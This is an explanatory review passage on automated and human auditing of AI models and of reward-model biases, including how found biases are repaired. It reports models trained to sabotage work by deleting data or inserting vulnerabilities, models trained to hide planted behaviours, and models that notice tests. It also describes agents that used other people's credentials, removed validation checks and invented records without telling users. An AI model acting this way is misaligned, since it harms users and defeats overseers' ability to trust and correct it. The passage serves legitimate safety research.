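With Petri, an open-source tool for auditing assistants, a researcher writes short seed instructions describing situations to test. An auditor model turns each one into a simulated conversation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript on several kinds of misbehavior. A person then reads the most concerning transcripts. In the first demonstration, Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) used 111 seed instructions on 14 models and drew out deception, attempts to escape oversight, whistleblowing and help with misuse. In some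 cases the models reported conduct that was harmless, which a count of whistleblowing attempts would not show.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how much a human reader adds to an automated audit. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and used two versions without this training for comparison. An internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 seed instructions. One researcher, who didn't know which models were the saboteurs, then had two hours to review the results.

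The researcher classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each of the three saboteurs was a saboteur and less than 50% confidence that either of the other two was. Petri's own summary reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

The judge's scores and summaries for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but the signal disappeared when the system combined them. Suppose that 20 out of 2,000 transcripts score 9 for misbehavior instead of 2. The average rises by only 0.07, which is easy to miss when the other transcripts' scores vary a lot. Averaging over topics hides Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces in the same way. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts one at a time.

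This is the most direct evidence that a person and an agent can do better together than the agent alone. But it comes from one person and five models, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. The comparison models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude models, and Treutlein and colleagues say the agent alone would have caught all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researcher missed some evidence too. When given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities, but this didn't come up during the game.

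The test also didn't include a person working without Petri. Nobody could have written and read 2,100 conversations in two hours, so the result shows the value of adding a human reader to an automated audit, but not how well the reader would have done alone.

In simulated conversations, a model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make tests harder to recognize, along with 70 scenarios. In a separate study, Anthropic showed a judge a Petri transcript next to a real one and measured how often the judge mistook Petri's for the real one. The rate would be 50% if the judge could not tell them apart. For coding tasks designed to tempt a model into reward hacking, it was 4.6%, rising to 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and code to work with.

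Unrealistic prompts can mislead an audit of a scalar reward model, because the model's preferences on invented questions may differ from its preferences on questions that users really ask. This can happen even though such a model is unlikely to deliberately behave well during a test.

### Useful tools that agents fail to use

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing agents on a much larger set of 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery, inventing citations and secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them to resist confessing, using one of two methods.

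The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behavior.

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Many raw-text openings, written by another model, for the target to complete | 58.0 |
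| Many prompts that lead the target to write the user's messages | 53.2 |
| Many prefills written by another model | 51.6 |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9 |
| Adjusting the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3 |

The three best tools have another model write a wide variety of inputs. When the investigator used the same techniques but had to write its own inputs, it did no better than with chat alone. Wang and colleagues' pipeline also starts from a wide range of generated prompts.

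The overall success rates average over large differences between behaviors. With Petri's summaries, the investigator recognized a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it recognized a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the weak overall result to Petri's standard seed instructions, which focus on opportunities for serious sabotage. Instructions covering a wider range of behavior might produce a different result.

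How the target model learned its behavior mattered at least as much as the tools. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents. It helped much less on models that had learned from conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared under the stronger of the two anti-confession methods. The model in Marks and colleagues' game also learned about the reward-model errors from documents, so it may have been an unusually easy target for both people and agents.

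Some tools also gave the investigator agent accurate evidence that didn't lead it to the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent might use a tool too little, fail to tell useful output from noise, or notice the evidence without forming the right hypothesis. Better evidence therefore doesn't necessarily produce a better audit. People can make the same mistakes, but AuditBench compares agents with different tools, so its results don't show whether people would make them less often.

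### Manual steps inside reward-model audits

The pipelines that audit reward models also rely on people, usually near the end. Wang and colleagues, for example, did a manual review before their final test. They also advise auditors to read the surviving attributes and the response pairs behind them even when the statistics are sound, because an attribute's description can be too narrow, as it was for the invented quotations.

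They expect the choice of LLM judge to make little difference as long as the judge is capable and broadly shares human values. That may hold for triple spaces, which few people would defend, but it is less convincing for debatable findings such as the suggestion to see a mental health professional. The researchers who built the pipeline can't settle such cases by checking them, because they may share assumptions about what counts as a fault.

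For JudgeBench-Pro, Lai and colleagues only had to check manually whether the two answers in a pair agreed, so two careful people should nearly always make the same decision. Movva and colleagues needed more judgment when they read the refusals that LMArena users rejected, because they had to decide whether each refusal was appropriate.

Manual inspection is therefore not a fixed standard for grading an automated audit. People can miss errors, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did, and they can disagree about what they want, as annotators did over bullet points. An audit that uses human reviewers should measure how often they agree, and it should allow for agreement by chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance:

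κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two reviewers each call 85% of the candidates faults. If each picked that 85% at random, they would agree on about 75% of the candidates (0.85² + 0.15²). Actual agreement of 80% therefore gives a kappa of only about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between a person and an LLM judge needs the same correction for chance.

### Which advantages have evidence behind them

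Anthropic argues that modern systems behave in too many ways for people to test by hand, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. This strongly supports using automation to run more tests. But people still choose much of what those tests cover, through Petri's seed instructions or Wang and colleagues' 20 topics, so thousands of conversations about sabotage may not reveal that a model tends to flatter users.

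Automated audits save human labor when a search requires many comparisons. In Wang and colleagues' full search, the judge compares roughly 135,000 to 225,000 pairs of responses over the 20 topics, assuming one pair for each attribute and prompt and few merged duplicates. A person who needed a minute per pair would take at least 2,250 hours, more than a working year. But a human auditor wouldn't search this way. The researcher who solved the auditing game in 90 minutes skipped almost all of the possible tests and went straight to a good one. A fair comparison would measure the time or money spent per correct finding, and nobody has published that for people and pipelines auditing the same reward model.

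The best-supported advantage of automated audits is that they can be repeated many times. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools on 56 models, with 16 runs of each combination, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. No group of researchers could do that many by hand. The results can still vary. The agent in the auditing game solved it in some runs but failed in most. Repeated runs let researchers measure this variation, which they could only guess at with four human teams.

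There is little evidence on whether people or pipelines report more false findings. In Marks and colleagues' game, false leads took up a team's time but didn't count against its report. AuditBench's investigator could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. Treutlein and colleagues included two models without the planted flaw, and the researcher correctly concluded that neither had it, but two models are far too few to estimate an error rate. Statistical tests give reward-model pipelines some protection against chance findings. People who form an impression from reading examples lack that protection unless they run the same experiments.

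The evidence is mixed on whether people are better than automated audits at noticing what nobody told them to look for. Wang and colleagues' pipeline found the preference for triple spaces, which probably no person would have thought to test. In the sabotage game, the researcher found many of the incriminating transcripts through one of Petri's scores, which was for bizarre behavior of any kind. Neither system had a specific description of what it found. People seem to have contributed more at the next step, deciding which oddities mattered and what they had in common.

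Researchers could test these claims by planting a dozen biases of varying rarity in a reward model, as Wang and colleagues did with three, and allowing the same number of queries to people, a pipeline, and people using the pipeline's output. Graders who didn't know how each list of suspected biases was produced would count the planted ones, check any others by experiment, and record the hours and computing costs. The test should also include a few reward models with no planted bias, so that an auditor who reports everything suspicious doesn't get the best score.

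## What should be done with a bias once it is found?

Repairing a reward model takes work and can make it less accurate, so a developer with a list of confirmed biases first has to decide which of them matter. That depends mostly on whether a policy trained against the reward model would learn to exploit them.

### Why a policy may never learn a bias

Training maximizes the reward minus λ times the KL term, which penalizes movement away from the starting model π₀. The policy that does this best has a known form:

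π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / λ)

If an attribute adds b to the reward of any response, ideal training multiplies the odds of that attribute by exp(b/λ). The attribute's frequency after training therefore depends on its frequency in the starting model's responses as well as on the size of the bias.

Two effects that Wang and colleagues measured in Skywork-V2-8B show how much the starting frequency matters. Bold text added only 0.39 to the reward on mixed prompts, but with λ = 0.1, a model that started out using bold in 30% of its responses would end up using it in about 95%. Triple spaces added about 1.2 on political prompts, which at the same λ would multiply the odds of using them by roughly 160,000. But if the starting model would write a fully triple-spaced response once in a trillion attempts, the ideal policy would still do so less than once in a million.

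Real training is even less likely to reinforce triple spaces, because an attribute is rewarded only if it appears in the policy's own samples.

The policy could still learn the habit gradually if a single wide gap already raised the reward a little. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to choose the best of several responses, as Fein and colleagues point out, and that text may not come from the policy. A bias toward odd spacing could matter in these uses even if the policy would never produce such spacing.

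### Policies trained against audited reward models

The most direct test is to train a policy against an audited reward model and see whether the predicted habit appears. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model in which He and colleagues had found a preference for padding. The study used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO, to train two policies, one against the original reward model and one against a version edited to reduce several biases. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the responses.

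| Policy | Training reward | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

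Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B both became wordier and slightly more sycophantic when trained on the original rewards. The edited rewards prevented most or all of this without lowering quality. Length increased much more for Qwen3-4B, so the same bias can affect policies to very different degrees. The sycophancy differences are small and rest on one judge's ratings.

Zhang and colleagues found that FsfairX strongly favors bold text and penalizes exclamation marks, and a second experiment provides a rough check of both biases. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) had FsfairX pick the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained Gemma 2 on those choices with DPO. After training, Gemma 2's responses averaged 18.6 bold markers, up from 14.8, and 0.24 exclamation marks, down from 0.42. Both changes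 are in the predicted direction, but the match on exclamation marks may be partly luck, because the chosen responses had more of them than the rejected ones about as often as they had fewer.

These experiments cover familiar habits that the policies already had. They give little guidance on rarer discoveries, such as the preference for invented quotations.

### Retraining on pairs where the worse response has the bias

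The most direct repair is to fine-tune the reward model on pairs in which the worse response has the biased attribute. To make these pairs, He and colleagues take a human preference pair, leave the preferred response unchanged, and have GPT-4o add the bias to the rejected one. They check that the preferred response is still better, then fine-tune on the new pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Because the attribute appears repeatedly in rejected responses, it should stop raising the reward model's scores.

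They also fine-tuned each reward model on the same amount of ordinary preference data, which shows how much of the improvement comes from extra training alone. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general accuracy. Each cell lists the model's score before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on ordinary data, and after fine-tuning on targeted data, in that order.

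| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60 to 71% of the improvement. Much of that came from one category, off-topic responses, where RM-Mistral-7B rose from 47.4 to 69.5 with ordinary data and to 74.3 with targeted data. JudgeBiasBench gives better evidence that targeting the discovered biases helped, because ordinary data produced only a third of the gain for FsfairX and a fifth for RM-Mistral-7B. The Skywork model barely improved on either test. General accuracy changed little, ranging from a gain of 1.7 points for FsfairX to a loss of 1.3 for RM-Mistral-7B.

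Lai and colleagues did something similar with LLM judges. They added the biases that BiasScope had found to the rejected responses in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained two judges on the result with DPO. Mistral-7B's error rate on RewardBench fell from 14.3% to 13.3%, and LLaMA-3.1-8B's fell from 21.5% to 20.3%. Training on the unmodified dataset raised the error rates to 20.6% and 23.2%, so the added biases mostly prevented an increase in errors that the dataset would otherwise have caused. The test used ordinary pairs from RewardBench, where BiasScope had also searched for the biases, so it doesn't show whether the judges became harder to mislead when someone adds a bias on purpose.

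Pathmanathan and Huang retrain the reward model on individual failures without naming a bias. They start with the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, because earlier research suggested that such pairs most influence what it learns. This gives about 2,100 pairs in one dataset and 3,750 in the other. They then search for variants of these responses that the model misranks. They add a good variant that scores too low to the training data as the winner against the original bad response, and a bad variant that scores too high as the loser.

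Pathmanathan and Huang then train a new reward model on the old and new pairs together. Its accuracy fell less on average than an ordinary reward model's when they padded, capitalized, repeated or misspelled parts of the test responses. They report no loss of accuracy on unmodified pairs and no loss of quality in policies trained with PPO or DPO. The main danger is that a variant may be mislabeled. If a response labeled good is actually harmful, retraining teaches the reward model to prefer it, so Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the variants where the budget allows.

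### Editing a reward model without retraining

Fein and colleagues remove a bias from the model's internal activity. They average the activity h at the end of responses that have the attribute, subtract the average for responses that lack it, and scale the difference to length one. This gives a direction p. The edit removes the part of h that lies along p:

h′ = h − α (p · h) p

At α = 1 the edit removes that part completely. In most scalar reward models the reward is a weighted sum of the activity, w · h plus a constant. The edit is then equivalent to leaving h alone and changing the weights:

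w′ = w − α (w · p) p

BiasReducer edits the weights with a formula of the same form, so the two methods differ mainly in how they choose the direction and the strength. Liu and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between preferred and rejected responses. They assign one of its features to each of seven attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy, and use controlled rewrites to establish what each feature represents. The direction for an attribute is the covariance between its feature and the model's activity. Single edits along these directions raised accuracy by 15.7 points on Arena-StyleConflict, a test of pairs where style and human preference conflict, compared with 0.4 points for the autoencoder's own directions.

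For each new dataset, BiasReducer then picks the attributes that most affect the rewards, without needing to know which responses people prefer. Combining several edits raised average accuracy over five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, which is still only about what guessing would achieve. All three averages are higher than those of RRM, a retraining method.

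Tests of this kind can make a repair look better than it is, because a reward model that simply reversed its bias would also do well on them. When Shinoda and colleagues applied an existing length correction to FsfairX, its accuracy on RM-Bench pairs where the more stylish response is worse rose from 49.8% to 80.1%, but its accuracy on pairs where the more stylish response is better fell from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. BiasReducer reduces this risk by choosing edit strengths that keep the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a fixed limit.

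Fein and colleagues' edits lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, if at all. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length or position edit and stayed at 70.1% after the uncertainty edit. They also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to school mathematics questions. The length edit reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct choices rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

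The right strength for an edit varies between reward models, so an edit copied from one to another can remove useful information. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence label a reward model preferred (low, medium or high) and whether the answer was correct. Completely removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-V2-8B, which already matched confidence to correctness better than the others. Halving the strength of the edit avoided the damage.

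Shinoda and colleagues intervene deeper in the network. They look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features (length, paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text), then hold each of these neurons at its median value. If m* stands for those fixed values, the comparison between two responses becomes

R(x, y₁; m*) − R(x, y₂; m*)

so differences that pass through those neurons no longer affect the result. In GRM, a reward model with two billion parameters, they fixed 1.7% of the neurons. The share of pairs in which GRM picked the response with more exclamation marks fell from 67.6% to 61.9%, and its accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 89.0% to 89.1%.

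For FsfairX, the tuning procedure selected fewer than 0.1% of the neurons, and the measured biases hardly changed. The reward model picked the longer response in 63.2% of pairs before the intervention and 63.4% after. Policies trained on its choices still scored 1.7 and 2.4 points higher on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by a language model, after adjustment for length. Something other than reduced bias probably caused that improvement.

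### Biases that resist repair

Fein and colleagues' edits did not work well on sycophancy or sensitivity to writing style. To measure sycophancy, they added a user's suggested answer to questions that each reward model could otherwise get right. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models favored it between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement lowered this rate only with side effects, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

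BiasReducer reduced sycophancy in the trained policies. But a sycophancy rating doesn't measure whether those policies also became less willing to agree with correct users, so the two results may be compatible.

Retraining has a mixed record too. In He and colleagues' experiments, ordinary preference data made all three reward models worse on RewardHackBench's sycophancy category. Targeted data reversed this for two of them, but the Skywork model still ended at 77.1, below its original 79.5. Safety was a weak point for the judges that Lai and colleagues trained. Mistral-7B's error rate on safety pairs rose from 13.6% to 20.2% even though its overall error rate fell, so a developer who checked only the overall rate would miss the increase.

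### Turning findings into fixed tests

A bias that nobody can fix yet is still useful for testing the next model. Lai and colleagues built JudgeBench-Pro this way. They added each of ten biases to the wrong answers in all 620 JudgeBench pairs, producing 6,200 new pairs. They kept the 1,341 pairs that Qwen3-32B misjudged in both orders, and four trained annotators cut these to 1,178, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.92. The modified answers are only 8.4% longer than the originals, so length explains less here than in some of BiasScope's other experiments.

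Four of five strong models did no better than guessing on these pairs, and the average error rate was 25.9 points higher than on JudgeBench. That increase is hard to interpret because of how the pairs were selected. Qwen3-32B would have failed some of them without any added bias, and one difficult question could enter the benchmark up to ten times. Testing the same models on the unmodified versions of those 1,178 pairs would separate the effect of the biases from the difficulty of the questions.

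OpenAI describes a similar process for turning findings about its trained models into fixed tests. It gives AI agents considerable computing power to search for misbehavior. The agents change a model's tasks and environments, observe its responses and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in the existing tests, OpenAI validates the finding and builds a fixed evaluation, which it uses to compare models and check whether a remedy works.

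The fixed version cannot adapt as the auditor does, but it gives every later model the same test. OpenAI cautions that a model may recognize a test and change its behavior, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Unexpectedly, in one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. OpenAI does not report how many of the auditors' findings survive validation.

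Fixed tests of a scalar reward model should stay informative longer, since the model is unlikely to recognize them. They can still become less informative if developers train on the same pairs, or on new pairs made with the same rewriter and descriptions.

### When a repair fits only the audit

A repaired reward model can pass the audit that guided the repair and still have closely related biases. This can happen when the description of the bias is too narrow, as it was for the invented quotations. Retraining on pairs with such quotations might remove the preference for them but leave the broader preference for false details, and the model would still pass an audit that tested only quotations.

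The rewriter can cause the same problem. In He and colleagues' training pairs, GPT-4o edits only the losing response. A reward model could learn to penalize traces of GPT-4o's editing while keeping its original preference. This is plausible because Fein and colleagues found that reward models respond to particular models' writing styles. If the next audit also used GPT-4o as the rewriter, the bias would seem to have disappeared. Having GPT-4o also make neutral edits to the preferred responses would prevent this, because traces of editing would no longer predict which response loses.

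A repair can also push a policy toward a different habit. Shinoda and colleagues applied two existing length corrections to GRM, then trained Gemma 2 on GRM's choices. Gemma 2 wrote shorter answers, but its exclamation marks rose from 0.50 per response to 0.66 with one correction and 0.62 with the other, which an audit of length alone would have missed.

A new audit can test for all of this if it differs from the first by using rewriters from other developers to add the old attributes to new responses. Comparing the results before and after the repair requires a common scale, because a repair can shrink all the rewards. Fein and colleagues' edits, for example, generally narrowed the average gap between preferred and rejected responses. Dividing each bias strength by the standard deviation of the model's rewards would correct for this. Suppose an attribute was worth 0.6 standard deviations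 with either of two rewriters before the repair. If afterward it is worth 0.05 with the rewriter that made the training pairs and 0.4 with the other, the reward model has mostly learned to recognize the first rewriter's edits.

The fresh audit should also repeat the search for biases from the beginning, using responses scored by the repaired model and a different judge to decide what counts as a fault. A new judge may flag preferences that the first judge missed because it shared them with the reward model. The test prompts should include some where the attribute is appropriate, such as requests for how-to guides when the attribute is lists, to check whether the repaired model now penalizes what it used to favor.

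Because searches vary from run to run, the auditor should repeat the fresh audit several times on the repaired model, the original model and a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The auditor should then measure any new finding in all three. If the original model also has the bias, the first audit missed it, but if only the repaired model has it, the repair probably created it.
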